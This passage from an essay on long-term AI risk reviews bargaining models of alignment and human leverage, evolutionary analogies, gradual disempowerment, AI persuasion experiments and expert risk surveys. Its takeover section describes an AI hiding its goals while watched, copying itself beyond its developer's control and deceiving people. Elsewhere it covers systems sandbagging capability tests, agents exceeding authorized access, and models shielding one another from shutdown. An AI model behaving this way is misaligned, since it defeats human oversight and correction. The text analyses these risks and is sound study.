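Once the AI is fully independent, every unit that people receive is one it could have used itself. It may still let them have enough if it cares about them. Giving up the share $x_h$ costs it $\kappa x_h$ of output, which has weight $1-\alpha$ in its payoff. In return, people's wellbeing rises from zero to 0.632, which has weight $\alpha$. The gain exceeds the cost only if

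$$\alpha>\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+0.632}.$$

With $s=5$, alignment has to be at least 0.76 when $\kappa$ is 10 and 0.97 when $\kappa$ is 100. If the AI has all the bargaining power, these minimums rise to 0.84 and 0.98. But if $s$ rises in proportion to $\kappa$, the minimum stays at 0.76, because the share people need shrinks as fast as the AI's use for it grows.

An engineer could not test whether a system was "97% aligned" in this sense, because the value of $\alpha$ depends on the units in which we measure the AI's output and people's wellbeing. If we measure the output in units ten times as large, $\kappa$ falls from 100 to 10 and the required alignment from 0.97 to 0.76, although the AI behaves as before. Mohseni therefore claims only that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whichever units he starts with.

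Even that claim requires what he calls insatiable goals, meaning that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people get from it. A system that tries to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another data centre, whereas one that tries to run a railway on time could not use a whole continent's electricity. He ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings. About 42% of them required alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it did not grow. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much the alarming result depends on a single assumption about goals that nobody has yet been able to observe.

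Geoffrey Hinton similarly argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

### Which systems spread, and which people keep leverage

Some of the many AI systems will leave people more than others do. Suppose well-aligned ones leave people a fifth of the resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones spread faster unless they are penalized, whether by a monitor, a developer who retires the model or customers who abandon it. If monitors catch a misaligned system with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources, it still spreads faster whenever $\sigma q$ is below 0.2. Catching half of them and taking half their resources gives 0.25, which is enough to prevent this, but taking only a third gives about 0.17, which is too little.

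Monitoring becomes fragile if AI systems do it themselves, because each misaligned system also means one fewer honest monitor. In the example, misaligned systems die out if they start with less than

$$1-\frac{0.2}{0.25}=0.2$$

of the population, and take over if they start with more. This is an uncomfortable result for companies like the one He and colleagues studied, where AI came to review most of the code that AI had helped to write.

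One very kind AI would not be enough to protect people either. Each system that cares about people would prefer that another support them, and the systems that give people the least grow fastest. In the model, a single insufficiently aligned system with its own resources eventually reduces people's share to $x_h$ or below.

All this assumes that a system spreads by keeping resources. At present, AI models spread because developers copy them and customers pay for them, and a model that robbed its customers would soon lose them. Mohseni acknowledges that such selection is more like domestication than natural selection, and counts this among his penalties. But he worries that developers will find misaligned systems harder to detect as the systems become more capable.

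People also don't all have the same leverage. If the AI can buy the same work from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without a deal. Human labour could be essential even if every individual worker was replaceable. Leverage would belong to whoever controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

In a worked case, an elite of 5% controls the chips and needs no alignment to stay above its baseline until $\theta$ passes 0.92. The other 95% already need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when $\theta$ is 0.5. The gap arises because the case also assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. Both assumptions are plausible, because people without savings can't hold out for long. People could then be doing well on average while most of them lost ground, which is one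 way gradual disempowerment might begin.

### Could AI keep people cheaply, or leave them alone?

Comparative advantage ensures that people can do something useful, but not that the work will pay for what they need. In the model, it means only that $\theta$ is below 1, whereas people need $1-\theta$, the value of what they add, to be greater than $x_h$. The gardener may be worth hiring at £20 an hour, but if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until he needs £30 an hour to live, his wages won't cover his living costs. Competition among AI systems for human partners would raise people's share, though never above $1-\theta$.

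Growth might instead make the share of resources needed to support people so small that giving it up would hardly be a sacrifice. Mohseni agrees that this would lower the alignment required, as happens when $s$ rises with $\kappa$. But an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to spend even that small share on them. Many people could feed a stranger for life without noticing the cost, but few do. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

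Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AI systems more freedom, expects that an AI will have less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI's goals are limited and people care only about consumption. If people also want to be able to correct the AI, they are harder to satisfy, because an AI with any goal of its own loses something when they correct it. Some alignment is then necessary even if the AI's goals are limited.

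An independent AI might also ignore people, which Mohseni's theory allows for. If it can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, they would keep the standard of living they had before AI even if talks failed, though the mutualism would be over. This outcome requires the AI to want very little of what people own, which is unlikely if its goals are insatiable.

Institutions are the most serious alternative to alignment, because they already protect many people who have little power. If AI remains a tool, people have to bargain with whoever controls it, and $\alpha$ becomes that group's concern for everyone else. If AI systems have goals of their own, contracts and property rights work as long as the systems gain more by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. Suppose trade with people brings an AI £5 million a year, and it discounts the future at 5% a year. All future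 trade is then worth £100 million to it today, so it would break the agreement only to gain more than that. If it hardly needs people and the trade brings only £50,000 a year, a gain of just over £1 million is enough.

Property rights could therefore be useful with AI systems that still need people but fail with the ones people fear most. Salib and Goldstein set roughly this limit on their own argument. A law could still bind an AI that gained nothing from trade, but somebody would have to enforce it. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on that AI's goals instead, and if the law were a constraint inside the first AI, it would be a form of alignment.

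These replies are only as sound as their assumptions, and Mohseni says he does not derive the main ones. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains more strongly, loses less in a conflict and can inflict larger losses on people. AI would stop needing people only if it could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the dependence may not end. The model also treats human help as all or nothing, with productivity jumping once people receive $\bar{x}$. In practice AI would probably stop needing translators long before it stopped needing electricians, which might give people time to notice and respond.

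### Horses, mitochondria and farm animals

Very unequal partners can stay together in nature. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, which puts the host in control. They survive because the host still needs them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

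Horses are a closer parallel to workers. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. There was no longer enough work to cover the cost of feeding them, even though they pulled carts as well as before and their owners had not turned against them. But people, unlike horses, start out owning land, voting and sitting on the boards of the companies that make the machines. They would have to lose that leverage before they were in the horses' position.

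Domestication lasts because one partner controls the other's breeding and care. Chickens have done very well from it in terms of biological fitness, since they vastly outnumber their wild ancestors, but few people would want to live like them. Mohseni avoids this problem by measuring people's wellbeing instead of their numbers. If AI fed, housed and bred people, a biologist might call the arrangement mutualism, but it is what people who hope for a partnership want to avoid.

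For now, developers act as breeders of AI, choosing which models to copy, modify or retire. In April 2026 the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such systems would copy themselves with variations, and the variants best at spreading would become common whether or not anybody wanted them. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the researchers propose controlling replication and changing selection pressures so that deceptive variants do badly. Stuff reports that they expect catastrophe to be less likely while people keep a breeder's control, though an AI could still escape.

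The blogger prior probability notes in *Is evolvable AI a threat?* that the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputed the threat from evolvable AI in July. His reply was titled "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". The words "not yet" suggest that the two sides may differ more about timing than about whether a breeder's control matters.

### Could people and AI become a single organism?

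It would be hardest for people and AI to stop needing each other if they could reproduce only together. Complex cells arose when two free-living microbes merged and came to reproduce as one. From then on, natural selection acted on the pair, so neither partner could ruin the other without ruining itself. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and AI could undergo a similar transition, and that it could begin very soon.

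In his view, this would require only a rule that everybody must carry an AI device and that parents must copy its contents to their children's devices. Pairs of person and device would then vary, reproduce and pass on their characteristics, which is all natural selection requires. Pairs that worked well together would leave more descendants. The devices would depend on people from the start, and over time the dependence would become mutual.

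An experiment with two strains of bacteria illustrates how an outside rule can keep two partners together. Researchers grew mixed communities of the strains in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used the rest to start 60 new ones. When they chose at random which communities to keep, the faster-growing strain took over. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains survived through 35 rounds, although neither tended to cooperate with the other.

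Those 35 rounds took 70 days. Thirty-five human generations would take about 900 years, while companies replace their AI models every few months. The model on a child's device would probably be obsolete before she could read. Most families would also use one of a few popular models, so selection would have little variation to act on. A mitochondrion can't leave its cell and breed elsewhere, but anyone with the files can copy an AI model. As long as AI can spread without its users having children, its survival doesn't depend on theirs. Rainey himself raises a more immediate danger, that a state or a religious group could write its own aims into what parents pass on.

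Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, call the question speculative. An announcement of their paper carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft acknowledges that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, though they led to more complex and stable forms of organization. Unlike a liver cell, a person might mind that loss. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), including Hochberg, use the more modest term "humanbot" for a person and an AI that work closely together, and treat the two as tightly coupled but still distinct. That describes anyone who uses AI today better than "a new evolutionary individual" does.

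### Could AI come to count people as part of itself?

Dan Hendrycks once argued that natural selection favours AI over people. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, still thinks that control over more capable machines cannot last, but he describes how a stable partnership might. An AI would judge an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of every person and AI system, each weighted by how much of the AI's own identity it carries:

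$$S=\sum_i c_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the wellbeing of person or system $i$, and $c_i$ is the fraction of the AI's identity found in $i$. When several of them contain the same part, they split the credit for it. Suppose a tenth of an AI's identity consists of memories it shares only with a woman it has worked with for years. She and the AI each get half the credit, so her weight, $c_i$, is 0.05. If many AI systems had companions like her, an attack on people in general would harm all those systems, so they would have reason to resist it.

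In Mohseni's terms, this is an AI with $\alpha$ above zero, so the proposal is a way to achieve alignment, not a substitute for it. Copying the AI could also easily weaken the bond. If a hundred running copies held the same memories, the woman's weight would fall to about 0.001. Hendrycks therefore wants shared histories to stay private and unique, but a company would have commercial reasons to copy a successful assistant. Hendrycks predicts that capable AI systems will tend to reason in this way. He cites studies in which models favoured systems with similar traits and protected other models from being shut down, though such loyalty among AI systems would not obviously help people.

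He also thinks AI systems would protect people out of prudence, because each model will itself be obsolete within a few years. An AI that discarded people when they stopped being useful would show other systems how it might treat them, and would strengthen a rule under which its own successors could discard it. Human pensioners keep their property partly because workers and judges expect to grow old themselves. AI systems that expected to become obsolete would have a similar reason to protect people, which would fill a gap in Hanson's plan. But they might not see the treatment of people as a precedent for how to treat each other, just as farmers who replaced their horses with tractors did not lose their neighbours' trust.

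Chakraborty also expects a stable partnership under suitable conditions. Governance is stabilizing in his equations, and in his simulations people and AI systems both benefit under good governance, with hardly any domination. His equations assume that somebody can govern. Mohseni asks whether people could still govern once AI no longer needed them, so both results may be correct.

### Using leverage while it lasts

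If people are going to lose leverage, they should secure good terms while they still have it. The first of Mohseni's six recommendations is to monitor how much AI still depends on people, as well as how capable it is. For example, a government could track how much of the work of making chips and supplying power still requires human labor. This monitoring would cost little and be useful even if the rest of his argument is wrong.

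He also advises people to keep the ability to act against AI's interests in case bargaining fails. That is riskier, because a switch that cuts the power to data centres, for example, would also be a tempting target for hackers and hostile states.

His third recommendation is to build devices that bind AI to future terms, and to do so while people can still stop its development. A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. People who foresee this may halt AI development even when both sides would gain from continuing. In one of his examples, these wasteful halts occur in 65% of the possible future situations if the AI has no alignment and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8, because the partly aligned AI gives people such a good deal at first that they have more to lose by going on. The halts disappear only when alignment is nearly perfect.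 Nobody has yet designed a device that would bind an AI that can outthink those enforcing the terms.

People should not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone. If they stop every system that scores too highly on a test, a capable system that is likely to escape detection does better by hiding what it can do. Even a well-aligned system might do this if it expected to do good by continuing to run, so concealment would not prove bad intentions. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on such tests. A rule that also considered alignment and dependence would weaken the incentive to hide ability, if people could measure them.

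The remaining recommendations follow from the results on selection and leverage. Penalties for misaligned systems should be at least as large, on average, as what aligned systems give up for people, and the monitors should come from outside the population of AI systems they monitor. Governments should also consider who benefits from control of computing. Limits on chips might keep AI dependent on people for decades, but most people would have no say in how the few who controlled the chips used their power.

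## What are the worst outcomes, and how likely are they?

AI systems, or the people who control them, might keep treating other people well after they stop needing them. The loss of leverage would end in catastrophe only if something else also went wrong and people couldn't fix it. This could happen by at least four overlapping routes, and the evidence for their early steps is much better for some than for others.

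### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the idea of gradual disempowerment in 2025, think that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need. For example, a government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, and a company has to pay people enough that they come to work.

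People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. As AI became cheaper and better than people at one job after another, employers would replace workers, who would lose their say in economic decisions along with their wages. AI would also produce most of the articles, songs and arguments that shape what people want. The state would no longer depend on workers for revenue and could let AI systems draft its laws and run its offices, efficiently but with little democratic participation. Each change would make the others easier, because people who earn nothing have less to offer politicians, and people whose culture is written largely by AI might come to accept their loss of influence.

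*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of getting it back. They might still be numerous and rich, and might still vote. For example, a parliament might order the health ministry to reopen some hospitals and be told by the ministry's AI that the budget does not allow it, when nobody in the country understands the budget well enough to disagree. The country could recover if it still had people who could learn the work and a way to put them in charge, but probably not if its food supply, courts and police all ran on the systems it wanted to replace.

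The evidence for the early steps comes mostly from individuals. Sharma and colleagues wanted in principle to measure every form of disempowerment but chose one they could observe, and looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or borrowed values. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people came to review a smaller share of the code. Both findings fit the account, but people have always handed over work they found tedious, and neither finding shows an institution that has stopped serving people.

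*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes criticising the argument domain by domain, points out that wages are not the only income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half. Even if machines made every film and song, people with money would still decide which ones sell. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have great wealth and formal power, and if their AI was aligned, it would truthfully warn them that they were about to lose control, so it is hard to see why they would let that happen.

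The notes conclude that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a small elite that keeps power while everybody else loses it. They guess that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either. Defenders of the original account reply that someone who owns a share of today's stock market may not own the firms that matter after a technological upheaval, and that an AI can do what its developer wants without serving humanity as a whole. The critics seem to be right that total disempowerment is harder to explain than partial disempowerment, but families outside the elite would lose power in either case.

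The same notes describe one way even the owners might lose. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other companies adapt their models. Customers prefer an AI that flatters them to one that tells them the truth. They come to believe that it is fine for AI to spend a growing part of the economy on its own purposes, and they dismiss people who object as snobs or cranks. Some sensible investors keep their share for a while, but there are fewer of them each year. This scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. The misalignment may not last, since people would also have millions of AI systems working on alignment.

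Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe, and nobody organizes a general strike or founds a party to stop it. People also respond to what they expect, not just to what has happened. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect to lose their livelihoods could revolt before AI had taken many jobs. This makes a smooth decline less likely, though a violent conflict over AI could also end very badly.

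### Coercion through brain interfaces

Some writers on existential risk argue that brain–computer interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent by removing three weaknesses. Dictators have never been able to see what their subjects think, so a careful opponent can applaud at rallies for thirty years and then help organize a coup. Riots provoked by mass arrests can also weaken a dictatorship, as can officials' envy of life abroad.

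People might accept implants for ordinary reasons, such as treating an illness or keeping a job. Companies would record brain activity to improve their products, and the state would demand the recordings. With enough recordings, software might detect hostility towards the leader even in people who had never spoken of it. If the devices could also stimulate the brain, the state could punish a rebellious thought with pain, or dampen anger and strengthen loyalty until such thoughts no longer occurred. A captured dissident given an implant might willingly lead the police to his friends. The state could use the same methods on its own generals and secret police, who are usually best placed to overthrow it.

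Such a regime would be hard to reverse because the people who might reverse it would no longer want to. A foreign army could still end it, so it seems the regime could be permanent only if it ruled the whole world or was too strong for any rival to attack. The ruler would also die eventually, and the few people without implants could then fight over the succession. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2008 that brain scanning might help dictatorships survive, but he was considering the next thousand years.

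Present devices are a long way from finding a political opinion that someone is trying to hide, let alone changing it on demand. They can do only parts of this. Doctors use deep brain stimulation to relieve chronic pain, and researchers have found signs in the brain that a person recognizes an object he cannot consciously remember seeing. Neuralink's implants read attempted movements in a few dozen volunteers, who want the system to work and practise with it.

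A government would also need nearly total control over millions of people before it could force brain surgery on them. It could watch them more cheaply with AI, which can read their messages and track their faces through the streets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more such cases pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, which don't require implants.

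There is more reason to worry about implants if people buy them voluntarily, as they bought phones. A state would then need only access to devices already in use, so the danger would depend less on surgery than on who could read the data and whether the devices could write to the brain.

### Manipulation of people who rely on AI for judgement

Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote in a referendum usually can't check the whole answer. If a hundred million people consult the same few systems, whoever writes the systems' instructions can influence all of those people at once. The influence could be slight and differ from person to person, so that nobody would notice a pattern in their own conversations. A party that won power this way could then appoint the officials responsible for detecting such manipulation. If people had given up independent newspapers and experts, they might never undo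 the result, because they would have to organize against the manipulation through the same systems that carried it out.

Good evidence now supports one step, that AI can persuade people better than other people can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

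The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the groups of people.

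The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. The researchers then coached the debaters against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. They also tested a version of the AI that wrote short messages at human speed, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the fast version.

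The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants largely couldn't tell when a persuader said something false. That may be the most worrying result, because it means listeners' own judgment offers little protection against a persuader who doesn't care about the truth. In a separate test with real money, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

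However, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. They detected no remaining effect from human persuaders and no effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were also paid to spend a quarter of an hour on the subject, while an ordinary voter can stop at any time. A campaign that reached people once would probably change few votes months later.

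People who talk to an AI every day may hear the same argument repeatedly from a source they trust, and the experiments did not test the effect of this. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that equal access to AI would not remove the danger. Two parties with equally good AI might offset each other's influence, but the company that supplies both could still decide which positions its model will argue for.

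Even a thoroughly manipulated electorate can sometimes recover, so manipulation would probably become a permanent catastrophe only in combination with another route. An elite could use persuasion to gain and keep power, or a misaligned AI could use it on the people who decide whether the AI is safe.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

Suppose a company trains an AI to run its operations and unknowingly gives it a goal that conflicts with what people want. The AI behaves well while people are watching, because otherwise they would retrain it. It does good work, so customers let it write software, move money and manage power stations. It copies itself to computers its developer does not control, and pays or deceives people into doing what it cannot do itself. It acts openly on its goal only when nobody can stop it.

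Integration would spare such a system much of the work, because an AI that already runs a bank or a power grid would not have to break into it. Some of the people who took its advice every day might also trust it more than they trusted the officials trying to switch it off.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement could be gentle and would look much like the end of the gradual route. But it could be hard for people to regain control, and impossible if the AI killed everybody. An AI with goals of its own would have a reason to resist, and people who depended on it for food could not simply turn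 it off.

In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer accessed real computer systems without authorization, most famously at Hugging Face. These incidents show that capable agents sometimes exceed what people have allowed them to do, but they don't show that the agents seek power, since an agent may break into a system just to finish a task.

An AI takeover also requires five things. The AI's goals must conflict seriously with people's, and it must hide this. It must gain enough access, defeat the people and rival AI systems that try to stop it, and keep itself supplied with chips and electricity once people no longer help. If each of these had a 50% chance of happening, independently of the others, all five would happen about 3% of the time ($0.5^5\approx0.03$). But they aren't independent. A system clever enough to hide its goals is probably also good at gaining access, so the combined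 chance could be considerably higher.

People might also learn from a failed attempt. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before any AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. This is perhaps the best reason for doubt, though it holds only if the failures come first and governments act on them.

### What do experts and forecasters expect?

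The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others published as *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. One version of the question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

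Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a narrower question, about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel answered for two scenarios of AI in 2030: a slow one, in which it is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

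| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| 59 people attending a summit on existential security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
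| Expert panel, mid-2026, rapid AI progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

The panel's median estimate of catastrophic risk by 2030 was 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all such risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it was slow.

The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters have disagreed much more about extinction-level risks. According to Kauk, their estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten in a forecasting tournament published in 2023.

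Some of the more alarming results depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a group of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Five would still exceed 10% if people took pragmatic steps against them, including power centralization and a combined category of inequality and unemployment. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cause that.

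The answers also depend heavily on whom researchers ask. The 59 people at the summit were leaders and thinkers in a community that exists largely to prevent such catastrophes. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no stated deadline. By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers about their worries, which found little support for the headlines about extinction.

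The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue AI leadership. This could mean they expect a catastrophe or that they will tolerate very little risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

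Critics of the 2023 survey complain that it treats people who build AI as if they had special knowledge of what AI will do to civilization. They also note that AI Impacts, the organization behind it, already focused on existential risk. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's method is. Even if the method accurately measures what researchers think, the researchers could be wrong.

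None of these questions is about human–AI integration. Some specify how fast AI progresses but not how closely people live with it, so the answers do not show whether more integration would raise or lower the risk. The panel's question also would not count gradual disempowerment if people lost their influence without a tenth of them dying.

Kauk came slightly closer to asking about integration, in a survey of 241 language models instead of people. He asked each model for the probability of catastrophe and its most likely cause. One option, competitive pressure, included the risk that automating work could lead to dependence on AI. The models chose that option in 10% of answers and loss of control in 88%. Their median probability of catastrophe was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree partly because they learned from published surveys of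 people, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Someone who relies on a chatbot for judgement is likely to hear a figure near 10%, and may mistake a similar figure from a second chatbot for confirmation.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past cases of superhuman AI to count. Astronomers can work out from an asteroid's orbit whether it will hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A forecaster can earn trust by being right about many elections, but that record tells us little about their skill at predicting events that have never happened. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, they may not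 learn in their lifetimes which estimate was closer.

*Big bang, low bar*, published the year before, contains a good reply. People often have to make decisions with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on. Suppose a town refuses to spend £1 million on a barrier that would prevent £100 million of flood damage. If money is all that matters, the town is acting as if the chance of a flood were below 1%, even if nobody on the council has mentioned a number. A government that declines to estimate the risk from AI and lets development continue may likewise be relying on an unstated estimate that nobody can inspect.

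The reply shows that people cannot avoid judging the risk, but not that a survey's median answer is a good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have reason to object if a minister quoted 5% as if it were a measurement. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. This avoids much of the dispute over measures with small downsides, but for those with large downsides, such as halting a whole line of research, it may matter a great deal whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

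Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a problem with very low estimates in particular. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that their argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

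The same correction applies to people who are sure of catastrophe, but it changes their estimate less. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 5%. The overall risk is still about 71%. For AI, the formula is therefore most useful against confident claims that the danger is negligible. It cannot show how large the danger is, because the risk that remains if an argument is wrong is a guess.

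### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while good evidence about its dangers accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but those that wait for proof may act too late to protect people.

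The dilemma is worse for some routes than others. Researchers can test persuasion in a few months, and brain implants would need years of trials before millions of people had them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and can respond then with the help of more powerful AI. They could watch for it in tax receipts and in the number of officials who still make decisions, but they might have less power to act as the signs became clearer. A misaligned AI hiding its goals could give the least warning, because the first clear evidence might be its attempt to take over.

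## When does a small chance of catastrophe outweigh a large likely benefit?

A government that acts before it has enough evidence must choose between policies whose dangers nobody can measure. Its choice depends both on how large it thinks the dangers are and on the rule it uses to weigh them against the benefits. An invented example makes the rules easier to compare.

Suppose a country can integrate AI fast, integrate it in stages, or abstain. Fast integration is worth +10 to its people unless it causes a catastrophe, which is worth −1,000 and has probability $p$. Staged integration is worth only +6, because people get some of the benefits late and others never, but it cuts the probability of catastrophe to $p/4$. Abstaining leaves everything as it is, which counts as 0. The expected values are

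$$\begin{aligned}\text{Fast:}\quad & 10(1-p)-1000p = 10-1010p\\ \text{Staged:}\quad & 6\left(1-\tfrac{p}{4}\right)-1000\cdot\tfrac{p}{4} = 6-251.5p\\ \text{Abstain:}\quad & 0\end{aligned}$$

Fast integration is best if $p$ is below $4/758.5$, or about 0.53%. Staged integration is best between that value and $6/251.5$, or about 2.4%. Above that, abstaining is best for the country.

If the probability of catastrophe, $p$, is 1%, fast integration would turn out well 99 times in 100, but its expected value is −0.1, compared with about 3.5 for staged integration. So a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a large likely benefit without any special rule for catastrophes. Giving extreme outcomes more weight than they get in an expected-value calculation requires a further argument. Uncertainty about $p$ provides one, because the best choice changes twice between 0.5% and 2.5%, and published estimates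 of the chance of an AI catastrophe cover a much wider range.

### Choosing without a probability

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red or black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather draw from the first urn if red wins a prize, and they still prefer it if black wins instead. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices, because red and black cannot both have less than an even chance. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

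Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a formal rule for such choices in 1989. A person considers every probability she can't exclude, calculates each option's expected value under each probability, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule is less extreme than maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes. Under maximin, the country would reject fast integration even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

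Suppose experts can agree only that $p$ lies between 0.1% and 5%.

| Option | Expected value if $p$ is 0.1% | Expected value if $p$ is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.99 | −40.50 | 40.50 |
| Staged | 5.75 | −6.58 | 6.58 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 8.99 |

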